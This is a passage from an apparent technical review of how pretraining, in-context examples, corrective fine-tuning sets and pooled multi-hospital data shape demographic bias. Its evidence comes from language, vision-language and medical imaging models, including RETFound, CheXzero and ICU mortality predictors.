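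### Adapting a model through its prompt

Developers often adapt a model by putting instructions or worked examples in the prompt, which leaves its parameters unchanged. Pretrained bias seems more likely to survive this than other kinds of adaptation. Sivakumar and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.94 between the original gender biases of four models and their biases after prompting. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), found a strong correlation even when models were prompted to be fair or to be biased.

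A high correlation does not mean that the examples have no effect, however. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be exactly 1. The results for Llama 3 8B show the difference:

| Examples in the prompt | Average bias | Correlation with original bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| 100 that fit stereotypes | 30.6% | 0.97 |
| 100 that contradict stereotypes | 20.6% | 0.92 |
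| 100 of mixed kinds | 18.3% | 0.91 |
| 100 that contradict stereotypes, mostly about the most biased occupations | **15.1%** | 0.91 |

The last set nearly halved the bias by concentrating on the occupations where the model was worst. Some of the sets also lowered accuracy on unambiguous sentences, from 94.9% without examples to 90.5% with the ordinary contradicting set and 83.1% with the mixed one.

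Examples in the prompt can also shift gender bias in models that handle both pictures and text. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) gave six such models up to eight examples showing only men, only women or equal numbers of both. Single-gender examples mostly increased errors on the other gender. MiniCPM, for instance, had to choose between "his" and "her" for a person at work. Without examples, its error rate was 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men, but after eight examples of women, it was 27.2 points higher for men. The effect was much smaller in captions and absent when models answered questions about a picture, where the answers seldom depended on gendered words.

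Balanced examples sometimes increased bias. Phi-3.5 captioned men and women almost equally well without examples, but with four examples showing men and four showing women, its error rate was 0.75 points higher for women. Choosing the examples most similar to each new picture, a common way to improve accuracy, widened the gap to more than 2 points, partly because two thirds of the available examples showed men. Scores on standard measures of caption quality barely changed.

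Pretraining data matter more when a developer supplies no examples. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that biases in these models carry over when the models are used for image search without fine-tuning. It also cites a comparison of 131 such models in which the choice of pretraining dataset and filter best predicted bias.

### Corrective sets that differ from the population

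A fine-tuning set that matches the population may not correct a base model's bias. Wang and Russakovsky conclude that developers may have to deliberately choose a set that doesn't match the people or situations the model will serve. In their eye-bag experiment, the set that matched the test data gave the most biased model. Their reason for giving up representativeness, to counteract what the model learned in pretraining, differs from Newman-Griffis's.

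Developers can easily calculate the weights needed to change the proportions in fine-tuning data. Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs of women and 500 of men, and 100 of the women and 400 of the men have eye bags. Women then make up 20% of the people with eye bags. To raise that share to 30%, a developer divides each gender's desired share by its current share, which gives women with eye bags a weight of 0.30/0.20, or 1.5, and men with eye bags a weight of 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. Swapping these weights for the photographs without eye bags, so that women get 0.875 and men get 1.5, keeps the two genders equal overall.

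How much to rebalance the data depends on the model. A share of 40% nearly eliminated the eye-bag gap, so complete balance was unnecessary and might have reversed it. Corrections can easily overshoot, as MiniCPM's did. The same happened in another test by Sivakumar and colleagues, who began each prompt by stating that most people in certain occupations were of the less expected gender. Llama's average bias fell to 9.3%, but its correlation with the original biases became −0.47, so the bias had reversed in many occupations. Developers need to try several proportions, as with replay, and choose the one that comes closest to equalising the errors. Alloula and colleagues found that balance matters less when the pretrained model represents the groups alike, so for some groups no proportion will make much difference.

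Even when a developer changes the make-up of the fine-tuning data to correct bias, the test set should reflect the people the model will serve. The change can alter how often the model gives a positive answer. Wang and Russakovsky set each classifier's threshold so that the classifier predicted an attribute as often as the attribute occurred. A developer using a corrective fine-tuning set would need a similar step.

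A corrective set also works only against a bias that someone has noticed, and some biases will not appear in ordinary tests. To discover that a cat-and-dog classifier relies on the presence of people, a developer needs test pictures that include people, even if the fine-tuning data have none. Wang and Russakovsky changed one correlation at a time, and they acknowledge that a real task may involve several biases that require conflicting changes.

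## Evidence from medical models, from pretraining to the clinic

Newman-Griffis used the example of a diagnostic model to illustrate how the balance of criteria changes. The model starts general and then learns from smaller datasets, each less diverse and more informative. Medical researchers have built models in roughly this way. Those for retinal images are the easiest to follow because their developers describe the patients and labels at each stage, and one group has repeated the pretraining with data from patients in another country.

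### RETFound, stage by stage

RETFound is a pair of models, one for colour photographs of the retina and one for optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina's layers. In *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) pretrained both models without labels by hiding 75% of each image and having the model reconstruct the missing parts.

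| Stage | Data | People | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pretraining | 1.4 million everyday images | Not patients | None used |
| Retinal pretraining | 904,170 photographs and 736,442 scans | Mostly 37,401 patients with diabetes at Moorfields Eye Hospital, London | None |
| Fine-tuning for diabetic eye disease | Three public sets, the largest with about 3,700 photographs | India (two sets) and France | From a panel of three specialists to possibly one clinician |
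| Fine-tuning to predict a second eye's wet macular degeneration | Images from 1,566 patients | Moorfields | Hospital records |
| Fine-tuning to predict strokes and heart disease | A selection from a study of 353,157 patients | Moorfields | Diagnosis codes from hospital admissions |

The sequence only partly matches Newman-Griffis's description. The first stage includes no patients, so it cannot reduce human diversity. The data narrow to one hospital's diabetic patients, with an average age of 64.5, in the second stage of pretraining. Moorfields supplied about 22 photographs and 17 scans per patient, so the 1.6 million images come from far fewer people. The public fine-tuning sets are small, but they add people from countries mostly missing from the retinal pretraining data.

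Results depended heavily on whether the fine-tuning images came from the same place as the test images. On MESSIDOR-2, the French set, RETFound reached an AUC of 0.884 after fine-tuning on other images from that set, but only 0.738 after fine-tuning on APTOS-2019, the larger Indian one. The paper reports no such drop on IDRiD, the other Indian set, but it gives the same score and confidence interval for both kinds of fine-tuning, so one of the two results may be a copying error.

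Predicting strokes was harder. The photograph model scored 0.754 on Moorfields patients but about 0.59, not far above guessing, on UK Biobank, a national research cohort whose members differ in age and ethnicity and whose images came from different cameras. Such predictions partly reflect age. In a test on heart attacks, a model given only people's ages scored 0.63 when the patients were on average 5.3 years older than the controls.

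Label quality varied too. RETFound had its best score for diabetic eye disease (0.943) on APTOS-2019, which a single grader may have labeled. A model that learns one grader's habits will do well on that grader's test labels, so the score could overstate RETFound's accuracy.

### Pretraining in London and Shanghai

In *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of pretraining patients matters. They trained one set of models on 904,170 photographs from Moorfields in London and another on the same number from a diabetes prevention programme in Shanghai. The London patients were ethnically mixed and had an average age of 69. The Shanghai participants were all Chinese, had an average age of 47, and had much less eye disease because they came from community screening.

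They then fine-tuned the models on sets of about 2,000 labelled images for diabetic eye disease. The London labels came from clinical records, while two ophthalmologists labelled the Shanghai images and a consultant settled their disagreements. On Shanghai patients, the two kinds of model did equally well on every task. On London patients, the London models were significantly better in 3 of 12 comparisons, all for predicting stroke. Stroke leaves only subtle traces in the retina, so Zhou, Wang and colleagues recommend pretraining on local data where possible for tasks that depend on such subtle signs.

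Average performance was equal, but performance differed between age groups. The last column shows the gap in AUROC for diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) when the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of each frozen model.

| Age | Share of London images | Share of Shanghai images | Shanghai model's score minus London model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1.5% | 27.9% | **+0.073** |
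| 40 to 70 | 46.7% | 68.5% | Close to zero |
| Over 70 | 51.8% | 3.6% | **−0.047** |

Fine-tuning the whole model did not close the gap. The Shanghai set's 3.6% is still more than 32,000 photographs of people over 70, so a large number did not make up for a small share.

Ethnicity and sex did not follow the same pattern. The Shanghai model, pretrained only on Chinese participants, scored 0.111 higher than the London model on White patients in one test for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina. A likely reason for this difference from age is that age visibly changes the retina's blood vessels. The models' embeddings separated age groups clearly, ethnic groups less clearly and the sexes hardly at all. Alloula and colleagues similarly found that a group's share of the fine-tuning data mattered more if the model represented that group differently.

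The researchers also replaced a third of the London photographs with 300,000 synthetic ones resembling the eyes of people under 40. Overall performance stayed about the same, and detection of diabetic retinopathy in young patients improved significantly, even after fine-tuning. This is some of the best evidence that fixing pretraining data can help a group for which performance remains worse after fine-tuning. However, the evidence covers only one organ, and the subgroup tests used only London patients.

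### When retinal pretraining adds little

If a general image model can learn to recognise eye disease from the fine-tuning set alone, pretraining on retinal images is unnecessary. The evidence conflicts. Zhou, Chia and colleagues found that RETFound beat models pretrained only on everyday images in most tests. It sometimes needed far fewer labels, and in predicting heart failure it beat them with 10% of the labelled data. *REMEDIS*, an earlier Google project, also pretrained a model on everyday images and then on unlabelled retinal photographs. According to the review *Foundation models in ophthalmology*, that model needed 93% fewer labels than a fully supervised approach to adapt to an outside dataset.

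A larger comparison found less benefit from RETFound. Yew, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective as a Retinal-Specific Foundation Model…?*, fine-tuned RETFound and three general image models on data from Singapore and India and tested them on cohorts from several other countries. With the full datasets, RETFound scored 0.938 to 0.966 on eye diseases and the general models 0.914 to 0.965, which the researchers judged comparable. RETFound needed more than five times as much graphics memory for fine-tuning as ResNet50, the smallest general model, and processed images at about 60% of ResNet50's speed.

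When fine-tuned on 400 images or fewer, RETFound detected glaucoma better than ResNet50 but only about as well as SwinV2, a newer general model. Some of the apparent benefit of retinal data may therefore come from comparing RETFound with an older design. RETFound's clearest gains were in detecting diseases outside the eye from very small fine-tuning sets. With 100 images, it scored 0.705 for high blood pressure, compared with 0.648 for SwinV2 and 0.634 for ResNet50. These advantages mostly disappeared with larger fine-tuning sets.

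The two studies also measured uncertainty differently. Zhou, Chia and colleagues trained each model five times and compared the scores, which captures random variation from training but not from which patients were in the test set. Yew and colleagues resampled the test data, which makes small differences less likely to look significant. A separate study, *Detection of Disease Features on Retinal OCT Scans Using RETFound*, found that RETFound and ResNet50 were also about equally good at finding signs of disease on OCT scans.

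### Underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

CheXzero, a model for chest X-rays, started from CLIP, a general model of images and text, and was trained further on X-rays from a Boston hospital paired with radiologists' written reports. It was never fine-tuned on disease labels. Instead, a user gives the model two sentences, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and it picks the one that better matches the image.

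*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero on five datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On 666 images from Stanford, the model matched or beat three radiologists on average for several conditions, with AUROCs above 0.9. But how often it missed disease varied more between demographic groups than it did for the radiologists. In the Boston data, the model wrongly classified women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 as healthy more often than other patients, and the rates were higher still for Black women.

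Lack of data does not obviously explain this. Women account for 48% of the Boston images and Black patients for 16%. The groups that CheXzero most often misclassified as healthy were also the groups it least often misclassified as ill. This suggests that part of the problem is using one decision threshold for everyone. If the model gives young patients lower scores whether or not they are ill, a threshold that suits the average patient will miss more of their illnesses. The model's internal representations also contained much demographic information. A simple classifier could use them to identify Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while radiologists looking at the same images did little better than chance at judging race.

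In the Spanish data, the miss rate differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 of 48 findings. It differed by more than 20 points between the youngest adults and people over 80 for 45 of the 48. Some findings appeared in barely a hundred images, so individual figures are unreliable, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

Training on labelled diseases did not reliably narrow the gaps between groups. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a conventional supervised model of similar overall accuracy. The supervised model had larger gaps on the Boston test set and generally smaller ones at the other sites. Because these are different models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but it shows that a fairness ranking of two models at one hospital may not hold at another.

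General chatbots can have similar problems without any medical training stage. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, varying the patient's stated race and sex. The models were significantly less accurate for one racial group in 10 instances, and in 4 of these the group was Black patients. There were no significant differences when the prompts asked the models to reason step by step. All three models have since been superseded.

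### A small set of biopsied skin lesions

For *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou and colleagues assembled 656 images of skin lesions across a range of skin tones, each with a diagnosis confirmed by pathology. Leading models of the time did substantially worse on these images than their earlier results suggested, particularly on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Fine-tuning on this small dataset closed the performance gap between light and dark skin, which training on larger datasets had not done.

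This dataset was more diverse and more reliable than many of the larger ones before it, although Newman-Griffis expects fine-tuning data to lose some human diversity. Dermatologists, who label many skin datasets by eye, also did worse on dark skin. Using biopsies instead avoids concentrating label errors in the group that already had the fewest images, as would happen in a large dataset labelled by eye.

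The set was representative in skin tone but not in every other respect. According to *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*, the images came from Stanford's clinics between 2010 and 2020. Doctors usually biopsy only lesions they find suspicious, so ordinary moles are probably scarce. The 656 images are split among three skin-tone groups, so each group has only about 220 on average, including those needed for testing. The researchers sorted patients by the Fitzpatrick scale. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that this scale was never designed as a general measure of skin tone.

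A later meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, still found a disadvantage for darker skin, averaging 0.07 AUROC.

### Adding another hospital's data

A hospital with too few patients can borrow records from other hospitals. Newman-Griffis's hypothetical transplant model went wrong after its engineers did this, and experiments on real records show the same risk.

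Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, used intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals to predict which patients would die. Adding records from the hospital numbered 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Their explanation is that each added record has two effects. It gives the model more to learn from, and it can also make the training data less like the patients the model will serve. In the simplest version, the distance between the training data and those patients is a weighted average:

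$$\delta_{\text{train}}=\frac{n_1}{n}\,\delta_1+\left(1-\frac{n_1}{n}\right)\delta_2$$

Here n<sub>1</sub> is the number of local records, n the total, and δ<sub>1</sub> and δ<sub>2</sub> the distances of the local and outside data from the target patients. Suppose a hospital has 1,500 records at distance 0 and adds records from another hospital at distance 0.2. Adding 1,500 outside records moves the training set to a distance of 0.1, and adding 4,500 moves it to 0.15. Each further thousand records also improves the model less than the last, so the gain from size can shrink while the distance is still growing. For the family of measures that Shen and colleagues use, the true distance of a mixture is at most this average.

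To find compatible hospitals, they trained a classifier to tell each hospital's records from the target's. The easier the two were to tell apart, the worse a model trained on one tended to do on the other. The correlation was only −0.30, so the classifier's score accounts for about 9% of the variation in performance. The score still helped in a test at hospital 199, where training on the hospital's own data gave an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. (The paper's text attributes both of these changes to the least similar hospitals, evidently by mistake.) Differences between hospitals in their patients' age, sex and race did not significantly predict which pairs would be compatible.

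Data from dissimilar hospitals did less harm to the more flexible of their models. With a neural network, data from even the three least similar hospitals slightly improved results at hospital 443. This resembles Mohri and colleagues' finding that poor text harms larger language models less, though these networks were far smaller.

The effects on fairness were inconsistent. At hospital 443, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 58% to 83%. At hospital 199, the same step lowered it from 75% to 50%. That drop could amount to two people, because 96% of the hospital's patients were White and a test set of 400 would contain about seven Black patients.

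### The hospital as a shortcut

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a more specific way that pooling can fail, using far larger datasets. They took chest X-rays from four hospitals, with at least 100,000 images from each, and trained models to detect nine conditions, first on data from one hospital and then on data from two. They tested the models on patients from both hospitals and recorded the lowest accuracy among four groups, the ill and healthy patients at each. Adding the second hospital's data reduced this lowest accuracy in 43% of the comparisons, even though the test included patients from that hospital.

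The cause is that disease rates differ between hospitals and a network can easily recognise where an X-ray was taken. Suppose a model weighs the evidence in the lungs correctly and also knows the hospital. The odds that a patient is ill are then

$$\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid x,h)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid x,h)}=\Lambda(x)\times\frac{\pi_h}{1-\pi_h}$$

where Λ(x) measures how much more common the X-ray's appearance is among ill patients than healthy ones, and π<sub>h</sub> is the share of patients at hospital h who have the disease. Pneumonia appears in 6.82% of the images from the Boston hospital and 1.31% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). If Λ is 20 for two patients with identical lungs, the one in Boston has a 59% chance of pneumonia and the one at the NIH 21%. A model that gives a yes-or-no answer at 50% will flag only the first.

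A model trained only on Boston's images would apply Boston's disease rate everywhere and flag both. Adding the NIH images teaches it to recognise them and treat them as probably healthy. Its average accuracy may well rise, but it will miss more of the NIH's pneumonia cases. This fits the finding that harm was more common when the added hospital had a lower disease rate.

Compton and colleagues checked whether their models behaved this way. In 37 of the 47 comparisons in which worst-group accuracy fell, the models became more accurate on patients whose label could be predicted correctly from the hospital alone and less accurate on the others. The larger size of the combined dataset had hidden some of the harm. When the researchers cut it to the size of the original, the share of comparisons with a lower worst-group accuracy rose from 43% to 51%.

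Not every disease was affected. Adding data almost always helped with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, even though its rate also differs greatly between hospitals. An enlarged heart is easier to see than pneumonia, so the model is less likely to rely on a shortcut.

One remedy is to remove images until the disease is equally common at each hospital. For pneumonia, this could mean discarding about four fifths of Boston's roughly 16,600 cases. Balancing often helped, but in some comparisons a model trained on the balanced set did worse than one trained on images from either a single hospital or both. Setting a separate decision threshold for each hospital might recover some missed cases without discarding images, but it would not stop the model from relying on the shortcut at a third hospital that was not in the training data.

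### Predicting which hospital will help a group

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, returned to the 12 intensive-care hospitals to ask which outside data would help a particular ethnic group. They started with 1,000 local patients and added 1,000 from elsewhere. At hospital 458, every addition improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly every one lowered it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other".

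The obvious selection rules failed. Neither the group's share of an added dataset nor the number of its members predicted whether the group would benefit. The similarity score from the 2024 study didn't either, when they applied it within a group. What did track the results was mean discrepancy, the gap between how often the model predicts death in a group and how often its members die:

$$\text{Disc}=\left|\text{share predicted to die}-\text{share who die}\right|\le 1-\text{accuracy}$$

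The share of wrong predictions is at least the gap between the predicted and actual death rates, because each wrong prediction changes the predicted number of deaths by at most one. If 10% of a group die and the model predicts 25%, at least 15% of its predictions are wrong. A small gap does not imply few errors, since a model can predict the right number of deaths but pick the wrong people.

The measure has a drawback for choosing data, because a team must first train a model with each candidate hospital's data and collect outcomes for local patients, and it could then measure accuracy directly. The measure is more useful for explaining why a model fails. For example, if a group's predicted death rate is too high, the outside data may have come from sicker patients.

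Tan and colleagues also tried calibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities to match observed rates. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding data from the best, median or worst available hospital.

| Group | Best | Median | Worst | Best, calibrated | Median, calibrated | Worst, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | **+4.2** | +0.6 | −4.1 | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
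| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 | **+8.7** | +0.1 | −13.0 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 | **+2.8** | +2.2 | +1.2 |

The choice of hospital mattered more than calibration. The paper reports that combining the two also improved the worst outcomes, but its figures show this only for White patients. A plausible reason is that the calibration data came from the same mixture of hospitals as the training data, so the adjustment fitted the majority.

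Like the earlier results, these are limited by small groups. In a second dataset, from a Boston hospital, adding emergency patients to a model for urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points. Only 17 of the urgent admissions were Black patients, so the drop amounts to less than one person. The strongest evidence that pooling can harm a group comes from Compton and colleagues' X-ray data, where the groups were much larger.

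### What to measure before pooling

A team choosing between a large mixed dataset and a small local one should first set aside enough local patients for testing. If 5% of patients die, a test set of 400 contains only 20 deaths. Measuring a detection rate of 70% to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 deaths, or 1,600 patients. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because a model that predicted no deaths would be 95% accurate. Each patient group that matters also needs enough patients with the predicted outcome. If a group has too few, the team can't tell whether pooling the data helps that group.

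The team can then train three models: one on local data, one on the full mixture of local and outside data, and one on a random sample of the mixture equal in size to the local set. If the full-mixture model outperforms the local model but the sample model does worse, the benefit comes from volume, and more local data would probably be better still. If the sample model also outperforms the local model, the outside patients add something the local ones lack. The team should compare detection rates and false alarms for each hospital and group, at the threshold doctors will use.

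Before pooling, the team should also compare disease rates and test how easily a classifier can tell the hospitals apart. If the rates differ widely and the classifier separates the hospitals easily, the pooled model may use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting disease. To confirm this, the team can check whether the model misses more ill patients at the hospital where the disease is rarer. The team should also compare how the data were labelled. London's labels came from clinical records and Shanghai's from two ophthalmologists, so a difference between such sites may reflect the labelling rather than the patients. Having the same experts relabel a sample from each site would show which.

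Finally, the test should include patients the model cannot assess. *From validation to public health impact* cites a review of 34 real-world studies of AI screening for diabetic retinopathy. The pooled detection rate was 94%, but only among images good enough to grade. If 15% of people with the disease had unusable photographs, the software would detect about 80% of cases, and the clinic would need another way to examine the people whose photographs were unusable. Income level and camera type explained part of the variation between studies, so a team can't assume its clinic will match the average.
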